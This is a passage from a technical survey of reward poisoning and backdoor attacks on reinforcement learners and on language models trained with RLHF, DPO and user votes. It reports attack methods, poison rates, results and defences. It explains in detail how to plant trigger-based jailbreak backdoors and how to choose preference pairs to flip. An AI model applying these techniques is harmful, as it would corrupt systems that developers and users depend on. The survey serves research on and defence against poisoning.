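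A separate experiment added noise to artificial problems to test whether errors changed the verdict. When the margin was more than 0.1 from zero, noise in the reward parameters hardly affected the verdict. Closer to zero, agreement fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even small errors in the features often did. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, where a defender has to estimate the features. The paper therefore offers no guarantee that a verdict about the learned features holds for the original task.

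### Backdoors in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks in place of tables or fixed features. Xu and Singh (2025) designed a reward attack for this setting that doesn't require knowledge of the victim's algorithm, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used it as a baseline. It comes with three measures, all necessary for a fair comparison: the average distance between the victim's actions and the target policy's, the total change in reward, and the largest single change.

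Nearly all the attackers in this line of work operate inside the training loop and see each action before deciding how to alter its reward. The adaptive attacker of Zhang and colleagues must also read the learner's internal estimates. The main exception is the attack on a planning agent, where the attacker rewrites the rewards before the agent starts.

An outsider might gain access to an agent's training loop by supplying the simulator. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give this as a practical example of their threat model and cite three papers on backdoors for it, including *TrojDRL* (2020) by Kiourti and colleagues and *SleeperNets* (2024) by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea. A backdoor can be thought of as a target policy that matches the normal one except in states that contain the trigger. The agent must encounter the trigger during training to receive an altered reward for it. An attacker who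 can change only rewards must therefore pick a trigger that occurs naturally, whereas one who supplies the simulator can insert a trigger.

A backdoor can also require only a small total change in reward in a problem that isn't formally attackable. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and when the trigger is present, the correct action earns 1 and the attacker's action earns 0. Lowering the correct action's reward to 0 only creates a tie, so the attacker also has to raise its own action's reward, say to 0.5, every time. The total change then grows in proportion to the length of training. But if the trigger appears in 0.1% of a million steps, keeping the backdoor in place requires a total change of at most 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. That is less than the limit of 2,000 calculated earlier for a million episodes of an attackable problem.

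## What changes when the altered rewards sit in recorded data or in a model's context?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't act while it learns but trains on a fixed log of somebody else's behaviour. Each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Medical records are a typical case, since an algorithm can't try out treatments on patients. An attacker who supplies the log can edit it before training starts, as with poisoned text, and doesn't have to wait for the learner to sample the target action. But an attacker who can change only the rewards still depends on which actions the log contains.

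### The cheapest edit to a log

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, worked out the smallest change to logged rewards that makes a chosen policy optimal. Their attacker knows the log and the learning method. The victim averages the logged rewards for each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and calculates the best policy for the result. The attacker solves

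$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha\quad\text{such that}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)$$

Here $r^0$ is the list of true rewards, $r$ the altered list, $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy and $Q$ the values the victim will calculate from $r$. The attacker picks the margin $\varepsilon$ and the norm $\alpha$ used to measure the size of the attack. The size is the sum of the absolute changes when $\alpha=1$, the Euclidean length of the change when $\alpha=2$, and the largest single absolute change when $\alpha=\infty$. The problem is convex, so standard software finds the smallest attack.

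In the smallest example, an agent can stay in its current state for a reward of 1 or move to the only other state for a reward of 0. The log has four entries, one for each action in each state. The attacker wants the agent always to move, with a margin of 1. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by straight-line distance, swaps the rewards so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0, which changes all four rewards by 1 each.

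Ma and colleagues proved that such an attack exists for every target policy, provided the log contains every action in every state at least once. The attacker can choose any table of values that ranks the target policy's actions highest, then calculate the rewards that would produce it. The proof allows reward changes of any size and requires a learner that keeps a separate entry for each action. It would not hold for a learner with shared features, which made some targets unreachable in linear problems.

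The cost behaves differently from that of an online attack. Let $D$ be the most by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, margin included. The smallest possible value for the largest single change then lies between

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,D\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,D$$

however long the log is. (The same two factors set the thresholds for attacks on Q-learning.) But the total change can grow in proportion to the log. In the earlier bandit example, subtracting 0.5 from arm 1's rewards came to a total of only 100 over 10,000 rounds, because the learner soon stopped pulling that arm. A log of 10,000 rounds split evenly between the arms has 5,000 rewards for arm 1, and the same subtraction adds up to 2,500. With a log ten times as long it would be 25,000. The definition of "attackable" from the previous section, which requires the cost to grow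 more slowly than training time, therefore doesn't carry over to a log, because nothing the attacker does makes the unwanted action rarer.

The changes can still be small relative to the rewards. In one experiment, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 logged steps to drive to a particular point, and the attacker made it learn to stop about one unit away. The alteration had a Euclidean length of 0.73, against 112.94 for the original rewards. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.04 per reward. In two grid mazes, the lengths were 2.64 against 21.61 and 0.38 against 11.09. Minimising Euclidean length favours many small changes. An attacker who instead minimises the total absolute change can succeed by altering only a small fraction of the rewards.

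### Learners that distrust gaps in the log

If a learner ranks actions by their average logged reward, an attacker can make a rare action look good with a small total change. If arm 2 appeared only 10 times in the log, raising each of those rewards by 0.5, a total change of 5, would make it look better than arm 1. Current offline algorithms tend to be pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions the log doesn't cover well. Pessimism is meant to guard against rewards that are high by chance, but it also restricts an attacker to policies that the log covers.

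In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) attacked pessimistic learners without knowing which algorithm the victim would use. The attacker needs the whole log and trains several agents on it. One agent learns from rewards with their signs reversed, which yields a bad policy that the log covers, and the others learn good policies. The attacker then raises the logged rewards for actions close to the bad policy's and lowers them for actions close to those of the good policies. The goal is only to give the victim a low score, which is less demanding than making it follow a chosen policy.

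The attacker had a generous budget. It could change any single reward by up to twice the largest reward in the log, and could change the rewards in total by as much as flipping the signs of a random 30% of them would. The table gives the victim's score on logs from three simulated robots, where higher is better. A "replay" log holds what an agent recorded during its own training, a "medium" log comes from one mediocre policy, and a "mixed" log combines mediocre and expert behaviour.

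| Log | No attack | Attack by Xu and colleagues | Random 30% reversed | Better of two attacks adapted from online learning | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, mixed | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, mixed | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 16.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, replay | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 67.7 |
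| Walker2D, replay | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

The new attack did the most harm on four of the six logs. On the Half-Cheetah replay log, however, it lowered the score by only 6.5 points, while one of the adapted attacks reduced the score to nearly zero. A developer who tested a learner only against the new attack could therefore badly overestimate the learner's robustness. Summed over the six logs, the new attack cut scores by 32% and random reversals by 15%.

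The two Walker2D rows suggest how much coverage matters. Without an attack, the scores are nearly the same. Reversing every reward destroys performance on the replay log, which contains plenty of bad behaviour to learn from. On the medium log it costs only 14 points, presumably because a pessimistic learner stays close to the one policy it has seen, whatever the rewards. (The two victims used different algorithms, which may explain part of the gap.)

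### Backdoors in shared datasets

An attacker who can also edit the logged states doesn't need a trigger that occurs naturally. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) alters states and actions as well as rewards. Its attacker publishes a dataset for others to train on and doesn't need access to the environment or the training.

The attacker first trains an agent on the log to earn as little reward as possible, which reveals the worst action in each state. The attacker then takes a random share of the entries, adds the trigger to the state, replaces the action with the worst one and assigns a fairly high reward. Just lowering the reward of good actions would be weaker, because it would discourage those actions without teaching the victim agent which bad one to take.

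Gong and colleagues tested nine algorithms on three simulated robots and a driving task, and poisoned 10% of each dataset, which meant altering between 10,000 and 200,000 entries. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, it fell by 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7% for the robots and 47.4% for the driving task. These percentages are measured on a scale that runs from the worst agent to the best clean one. For the robots, showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps did more damage than showing it for 100 single steps spread over the episode, perhaps because a robot can recover from one bad movement more easily than from several in a row.

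Further training on clean data barely helped, improving performance with the trigger present by 8.1% in one task and by less than 4% in the others. Two methods for finding poisoned entries had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34 (1 is perfect detection). The experiments tested no poison rate below 10%, so they don't show how little poison would have been enough.

One of the nine algorithms, behavioural cloning, imitates the logged actions and ignores the rewards, so changing the rewards alone would have had no effect on it. The trigger still cut its performance in the hopping task by 86.4%. For that learner, the attack works just like poisoned fine-tuning text, since the attacker has written the output to imitate.

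### Decision transformers

A decision transformer also learns by imitation, but it uses rewards. It is a sequence model, like a language model, that predicts the next action from past states and actions and the return still to come. When a user asks for a high return, the model produces the kind of action that came before high returns in the log.

Each step's label is the sum of the rewards from that step on, so altering one reward can relabel a whole episode. If an episode has rewards of 0, 0 and 1, changing the last reward to 10 raises the label at every step from 1 to 10. A model asked for a return of 10 would then tend to copy all three actions. An attacker could in principle promote bad episodes this way without changing any actions, but those actions must already be in the log, and the false return must be close to what users will ask for. This reasoning is based on how the model trains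 and doesn't establish how many episodes a real attack would require. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) mentions earlier work on making decision transformers robust to corrupted logs, but it studies a model whose weights the attacker never affects.

### False rewards in the context

The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) trains on many tasks, learning to predict each task's best action from a record of that task's actions and rewards. In a new task, it starts with an empty record, adds each action and reward, and chooses better as the record grows. Its weights stay fixed during the new task, so all the learning there happens in the context.

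An attacker who alters the rewards as they are recorded can therefore mislead the model after training has ended. The effect should end when the false entries leave the input, as with attacks on a fixed forecasting model. Sasnauskas and colleagues call this attack test-time reward poisoning. They point to evidence that language models can also learn from rewards in their context, where outside tools or retrieved documents could plant false information.

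Their main test was a bandit with five arms, average rewards between 0 and 1, and 500 pulls. The attacker altered each reward with a probability of 40% and wanted only to make the model earn less. In the simpler version, it added a fixed amount to each arm's reward, with a penalty to discourage the Euclidean norm of the five amounts from exceeding 3. This limit is loose, since subtracting 2 from the best arm's reward 40% of the time lowers its apparent average by 0.8, enough to make it look worse than nearly any other arm.

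Sasnauskas and colleagues defended the model by training it further against attackers that were learning at the same time. In each of 200 tasks, an attacker learned to reduce the model's true reward, while the model learned to predict the best action from the falsified record. They also trained an adaptive attacker, a second transformer that reads the true history before choosing each false reward. The table shows the regret over 500 pulls, where lower is better. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

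| Learner | No attack | Random alterations | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPT | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| DPT trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm | 9.1 | 34.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| A version of UCB designed to resist false rewards | 15.8 | 32.0 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

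The fixed attack raised the standard model's regret fivefold, though the two conventional algorithms did even worse. Training against fixed attackers removed most of the damage from fixed attacks but gave little or no protection against an adaptive attack, since the difference from the standard model was well within the margin of error. Training against adaptive attackers worked much better, but it seems to have made the model worse without an attack. Neither kind of training helped against random alterations.

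An attacker that adapts can also make up for limited access to the rewards. When the attacker could alter only 10% of the rewards, the standard model's regret was 60.2 under an adaptive attack, about the same as under a fixed attack on 40%. The attackers are trained networks and may be far from optimal, so a better attacker could do more damage than these figures show.

The navigation task was a 5 × 5 grid with two hidden goals, worth 1 and 2 points for every step the agent spent there. The attacker could raise or lower a reward by 1, again at 40% of the steps. An attack trained against the standard model cut its score from 306.8 to 143.5. The defended model scored 242.2 under an attack trained against it and 267.4 without an attack, so the defence lowered the no-attack score by about 13%. In a third task, where the agent navigated from images, the defended model scored 104.8 under attack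 and 112.7 without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This defence requires someone to supply the best action in every training task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best action, the defended model's regret under a fixed attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. A developer who doesn't know the best actions would get less protection.

### Certificates for offline agents

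Adversarial training protects only against attacks similar to those it used. For offline agents, the partition-and-vote defence described earlier can give a guarantee against any attack of limited size. In *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the developer splits the log by trajectory (one recorded sequence of steps), trains a policy on each part, and has the policies vote on every action.

The first guarantee is that the agent's action in a given state won't change. As with classifiers, it holds against $K$ added or deleted trajectories if the winning action leads by more than $2K$ votes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes.

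The second guarantee is a minimum total reward for the episode. It is harder to calculate because one changed action leads to different states, where the attacker may be able to change further actions. The method works out which actions an attacker with $K$ changes could force in each state, traces the episodes that could result, and takes the lowest total reward. An agent can have a large lead in nearly every state and still have a poor minimum. In the video game Pong, for example, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the point.

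Wu and colleagues strengthen such critical states by also counting votes from the preceding steps, since the right action often stays the same for a while. Suppose 50 policies split 26 to 24 at the critical step, but 40 to 10 in favour of the same action at each of the four steps before. The last vote alone is not safe against even one poisoned policy. Over all five steps, the action leads by 186 votes to 64, a margin of 122. A poisoned policy can switch its vote at all five steps and shrink that margin by at most 10, so the action is now safe against 12 poisoned policies. However, old votes can outweigh new ones when the situation has changed. Calculating the exact minimum reward also becomes NP-complete, which makes it intractable in practice for large cases, so the method calculates a guaranteed lower bound instead.

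Both guarantees allow the attacker to rewrite a trajectory completely, so they cover false rewards, false actions and planted triggers. But a trajectory with a single altered reward counts as much towards the attacker's limit as an invented one. The backdoor of Gong and colleagues altered a random 10% of the entries. The robots' trajectories have up to 1,000 steps, so practically every full-length one would contain altered entries, and a certificate that tolerates a few dozen changed trajectories would not protect against this attack.

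## How much poisoned human feedback does it take to change a language model?

Human feedback, too, usually reaches a language model as recorded data, typically as comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. An attacker among the annotators can flip a comparison by marking the worse answer as the better one. The effect of a flipped comparison depends on whether the developer trains the language model on it directly or first uses it to train a reward model.

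### Where a flipped comparison enters

RLHF has two steps. In the first, the developer trains a reward model $r$ to score the preferred answer $y^+$ above the rejected answer $y^-$. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard loss, which rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

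The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers $y^+$. Suppose the reward model scores a safe answer at 2 and a harmful one at 0. A correctly labeled comparison then has a loss of 0.13, and a flipped one has a loss of 2.13. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the model's probability for the recorded choice, which is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one. One flipped label therefore has about seven times the effect of one correct label on the score difference, because it contradicts what the model has learned.

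Honest labels outweigh flipped ones as long as they are the majority. When a share $q$ of otherwise similar comparisons are flipped, the loss is lowest at a score difference of $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ in favour of the safe answer. This difference is 2.9 at $q=5\%$ and falls to zero only at 50%. A trigger changes this because only the attacker's comparisons contain it, so $q$ is 100% among those comparisons, however many honest ones the dataset holds.

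In the second step, the language model writes answers and learns from the scores. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Most of the studies below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. The flipped comparisons now act only through the reward model, and only on answers that the policy actually writes.

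DPO skips the reward model. The best policy for the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as described earlier, so the reward must equal $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the first loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

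A flipped comparison now affects the language model directly, even if the model would never have written either answer. Altering rewards only has an effect if the model samples the answers whose rewards were altered, and that limit doesn't apply here.

DPO has a weaker limit of its own, because its loss depends on how likely the two answers are relative to each other. If the attacker's answer becomes half as likely and the honest answer a hundred times less likely, the loss falls, although the model now writes the attacker's answer less often. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests this may explain why its attack had only limited success on new prompts, even though the models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs. After DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs, that share rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for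 another.

### Reward models are easy to corrupt

Most later work builds on an experiment in Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests with a trigger at the end, then marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as the better one. The attacker wants to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a published Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

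The first step, corrupting the reward model, took little poisoned data. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. With the trigger present, that figure fell to 42.5% when 212 comparisons (0.5%) were poisoned, to 28.2% at a poison rate of 5%, and to 27.2% at 10%. A model that reversed all its judgements would score about 27%, so the reversal was nearly complete by 5%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74% at every poison rate, so an ordinary test without the trigger would not have revealed the poisoning.

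The backdoor reached the language model only at a poison rate of about 5%, or some 2,100 comparisons, for both model sizes. Rando and Tramèr had expected this step to be harder because the attacker can't choose the answers that the model generates during PPO or label them, which is the reward model's role. They also suspect that RLHF is robust to false labels because honest annotators often disagree. More poison helps the attack by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and by putting the trigger into more of the prompts used to train the language model.

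The second effect depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO, an assumption that Rando and Tramèr call crucial. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear in PPO, and the model could not earn a reward for complying with it.

A lower rate, 3%, was enough in two variants of the attack. It worked when the attack covered only one harmful subject, though it then had little effect on others. It also worked when PPO went through the prompts twice, but less well than 5% with a single pass. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, since two passes at 3% show it more of them than one pass at 5%. The evidence for this is thin because the reward model was also less corrupted at 3%, with an accuracy of 38.2% on prompts with the trigger, compared with 28.2% at 5%. That difference alone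 could explain the weaker backdoor.

### Targets that the model already comes close to

Annotators can often rank answers but not add anything to the prompt. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has only this power and wants to make a model's answers longer, which raises costs for anyone who pays by the token. The attacker flips comparisons in which the shorter answer was preferred. To choose them, the attacker first excludes pairs whose two answers get very different scores from a clean reward model, because flipping those would damage the model's safety and attract attention. From the rest, the attacker picks the pairs with the largest difference in length.

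When an attacker flipped a carefully chosen 5% of comparisons, the average answer from a 7-billion-parameter model grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the attacker flipped suitable pairs at random. Careful selection also did less harm to safety. A separate classifier judged 9.9% of answers harmful after the selected flips, 13.7% after the random ones, and 7.4% for the clean model. The dataset has 330,000 comparisons, so if all of them were used for training, the attacker would need to flip 16,500, which is a lot of work for one annotator.

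The attack also worked as a backdoor with a common question word as the trigger. The poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's on 70% of questions that began with the word and on 54% of other prompts. Length is a convenient target because any two answers to a prompt are likely to differ in length. The corrupted reward model can therefore usually favour the longer one, and the policy can lengthen its answers gradually.

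*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack with a more specific goal, making a model mention a chosen company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. The attack uses no trigger, so it affects every user. The attacker publishes new comparisons with answers written for the purpose. In some pairs, the attacker ranks a favourable mention above an ordinary poor answer. Other pairs rank it above an unfavourable mention, and a third kind ranks the ordinary poor answer above the unfavourable mention.

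| | Dataset of discussions from Reddit | Dataset of assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in the clean dataset | 349,000 | 44,000 |
| Poisoned comparisons added | 3,500 (1%) | 2,000 (4.6%) |
| Clean reward model prefers the attacker's answer to the original best answer | 64.7% | 22.2% |
| Poisoned reward model does so | 89.8% | 87.8% |

The researchers used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The model generates 32 answers to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the answer the reward model scores highest. This can amplify a rare behaviour quickly. If 1% of answers mention the company, about 27% of groups of 32 contain at least one such answer, so a reward model that always picked it would raise the share to about 27% in one round. At a starting rate of 0.01%, only 0.3% of groups would contain one. In most of the experiments, one round at least doubled the frequency of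 the mentions the attacker wanted.

The poisoned answers were also in the data for the earlier supervised fine-tuning, making up 5.1% of one dataset and 2.3% of the other. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for fine-tuning and for the reward model weakened the attack, as expected from the sampling limit. They recommend this separation as a defence because the poisoned comparisons are hard to detect. The poisoned answers closely resemble the originals and contain no odd words.

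Later in 2024, Fu and colleagues published PoisonBench, which tested a wide range of models on poisoned preference data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench found a log-linear relation between the amount of poison and the change in behaviour. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the poison rate, going from 1% to 2% matters as much as going from 5% to 10%, and the first few flips have the largest effect. Similarly, most of the fall in accuracy in Rando and Tramèr's reward models came from the first 212 comparisons.

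### When DPO needs less poison

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the trigger attack with DPO on the same Anthropic dataset. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons is enough if the attacker chooses which ones to poison, compared with at least 4% for PPO. When the comparisons were picked at random, DPO also needed 4 to 5%.

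To choose which comparisons to poison, the attacker trains a model with DPO on the clean data and ranks the comparisons by how strongly that model has come to favour the preferred answer. The attacker then adds the trigger to the top-ranked comparisons and swaps their preferred and rejected answers. The model learned most from these comparisons, so flipping them should have the largest effect in the wrong direction. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully), for a poisoned Llama 2 model's answers to prompts with the trigger.

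| Poison rate | Random, 2 passes | Chosen, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Chosen, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When 0.5% of the comparisons were poisoned, choosing which ones to poison made almost no difference after two passes through the data but a clear difference after five. The advantage of choosing also varied between models. For Gemma 7B, poisoning a random 4% of the comparisons worked nearly as well as poisoning a chosen 4%.

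An ordinary annotator couldn't choose comparisons this way, because it requires the whole clean dataset and a copy of the victim's starting model. A substitute model may not work, because different models rank the comparisons differently. The top 0.5% for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with the top 0.5% for the other two models, which shared 22% of theirs with each other. The realistic attacker for this method is someone who publishes or maintains a preference dataset and knows which open model people will train on it.

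When Rando and Tramèr attacked PPO, they gained little by poisoning the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists this kind of selection because it learns in two stages, first training a reward model and then using it to train the language model. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so an attacker can more easily work out which ones matter. A weaker KL penalty also made the DPO attack stronger.

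Without a trigger, the attack required far more poisoned data. To have a similar effect, flipped comparisons had to make up about 25% of the data even when they were well chosen, and about 50% when they were chosen at random, probably because they have to outweigh the unaltered comparisons.

Filtering out the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss, a common way to find false labels, missed most of the poisoned ones. Filtering out the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the comparisons the attacker had chosen to poison, but did poorly against random flips.

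### Poisoning two stages at once

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 left it unclear how much the supervised stage contributed to the attack. Rando and Tramèr had also used the poisoned answers in supervised fine-tuning, so their model had already learned to comply when a prompt contained the trigger. They say the attack works without poisoning that stage. Poisoned fine-tuning alone didn't give them a backdoor that carried over to new prompts.

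Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning and preference stages separately and together, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning used 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests followed by refusals. In the poisoned examples, the request ended with a trigger phrase and was followed by a compliant answer. The preference stage used the same Anthropic comparisons as the earlier studies, but the researchers added the trigger to a random share of them and flipped their labels.

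Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the fine-tuned model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero in every model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by contrast, clean DPO barely changed the success rate. The results probably differ because the clean comparisons here covered responses to harmful requests, which the backdoor changes, while the agents' clean data had little to do with the malicious command.

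For poisoned DPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, the paper adds the two poison rates together and calls the sum a total budget. But the fine-tuning rate is a share of 4,500 refusals, while the DPO rate is a share of about 42,500 comparisons, so the results look different when the percentages are converted to counts. The counts below assume that the researchers used the full set of comparisons.

| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoned comparisons | Total | Success after DPO |
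|---|---|---|---|
| up to 180 (4%) | 0 | up to 180 | 0% |
| 0 | about 640 (1.5%) | about 640 | 92.8% |
| 0 | about 850 (2%) | about 850 | 100% |
| about 23 (0.5%) | about 425 (1%) | about 450 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | about 210 (0.5%) | about 300 | 60.8% |

The paper puts the third attack's budget at 2% and the fourth's at 1.5%, a modest reduction. Counted in examples, the fourth attack replaced about 425 flipped comparisons with 23 poisoned fine-tuning answers. The attack in the last row used about a third fewer examples than the one above it, but the paper presents it as a larger budget that achieved less, since 2% and 0.5% add up to 2.5%.

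With PPO, neither stage was enough alone. Poisoned fine-tuning failed after clean PPO, and a reward model trained on 5% poisoned comparisons, about 2,100 of them, produced a success rate near zero if the fine-tuning had been clean. Together, the two attacks succeeded in the larger models. In Llama, even 0.5% poison in the refusals was enough for the 5% in the comparisons to take effect. The smallest Qwen3 model resisted the combination even at 10%. (One caption attributes the successful combinations to that same model, which contradicts the text.)

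The paper gives no mechanism, but the sampling limit fits the results well. Suppose PPO samples one answer to each of 2,100 prompts with the trigger. A model that complies 0.1% of the time would produce about two harmful answers for the corrupted reward model to reward, while one that complies 90% of the time would produce about 1,900. Poisoned fine-tuning teaches the model the behaviour, and the poisoned reward keeps later training from removing it. DPO can do both because its comparisons already contain the harmful answers.

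Two further experiments support this reading. In one, the two attackers used different triggers, as they might if they had not coordinated. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the reward model's trigger had almost none. Fine-tuning had not taught the model to comply when it saw the reward model's trigger, so PPO had little compliance to reward. The poison rates were lower than in the main test (1% and 3%), which may also have contributed. In the other experiment, a clean DPO stage came between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor largely disappeared during DPO, and PPO did not bring it back. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

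The last experiment also counts against the paper's conclusion that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor, which later poison can revive. In the two-stage runs, poisoned training replaced clean training, so there was no deactivated backdoor to revive. When clean training did come first, later poison failed to revive the backdoor.

Other differences between the two pipelines could explain part of the gap between DPO and PPO. The researchers set the KL penalty three times as high in PPO and trained only a small set of added weights, while in DPO they trained the whole model. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the model agreed to help, even if its answer had no harmful content. To measure severity, they scored the answers with a clean reward model and found that more poison in the fine-tuning data made the answers worse, even where the success rate hardly changed.

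### Votes from ordinary users

Many chat services ask users to vote on answers and may later train on the votes. These users can't write the answers, edit the data or see each other's votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether a user could teach a model something false using only prompts and votes.

The attacker gets around the sampling limit by asking the model to choose at random between an honest answer and the attacker's answer. The attacker then upvotes their own answer whenever it appears. Under such prompts, two 7-billion-parameter models produced the attacker's answer 47% and 68% of the time, and GPT-5 produced it 43% of the time. The attack then relies on the trained behavior carrying over to people who ask the question normally. Adding the normal question to the end of the attacker's prompt helped the behavior carry over.

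Most of the training used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. In the main setting, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One attack aimed to make the model describe a made-up animal as real. When choosing between the true and false statements, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 65% after it. With direct access to the training data, the attacker raised this to 97%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

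These figures are less alarming than they look, because a model that guesses at random would choose the false statement half the time. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model mostly gave its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of a dataset of up to 5,000 examples was poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code. With the standard 200 examples, the model left out a security check in 60% of its solutions to open programming tasks. Programmers often skip that check, so the poison probably only strengthened a pattern the model had already learned.

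The attack was also much weaker with DPO, at 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable. A company that trains on paired votes may therefore face less risk from this attack than one that trains on single votes, at least at this budget.

### The count and the rate

Hillel and colleagues also varied the numbers of poisoned and honest votes separately, using the false financial news. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned examples, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed those 100 with 10,000 honest ones. They suggest that honest feedback on other subjects doesn't cancel the attacker's signal because it pulls the model in unrelated directions. The result agrees with what Souly and colleagues found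 for supervised fine-tuning, but it rests on two-option questions about a few news items, in a model that chose the false news a third of the time without any attack.

Baumgärtner and colleagues' results on two poisoned datasets suggest the same thing. The larger dataset had less than twice as many poisoned comparisons and a poison rate more than four times lower, but the reward models were almost equally corrupted. However, the clean reward model already rated the attacker's answers much more favourably on the larger dataset, so the comparison is not conclusive.

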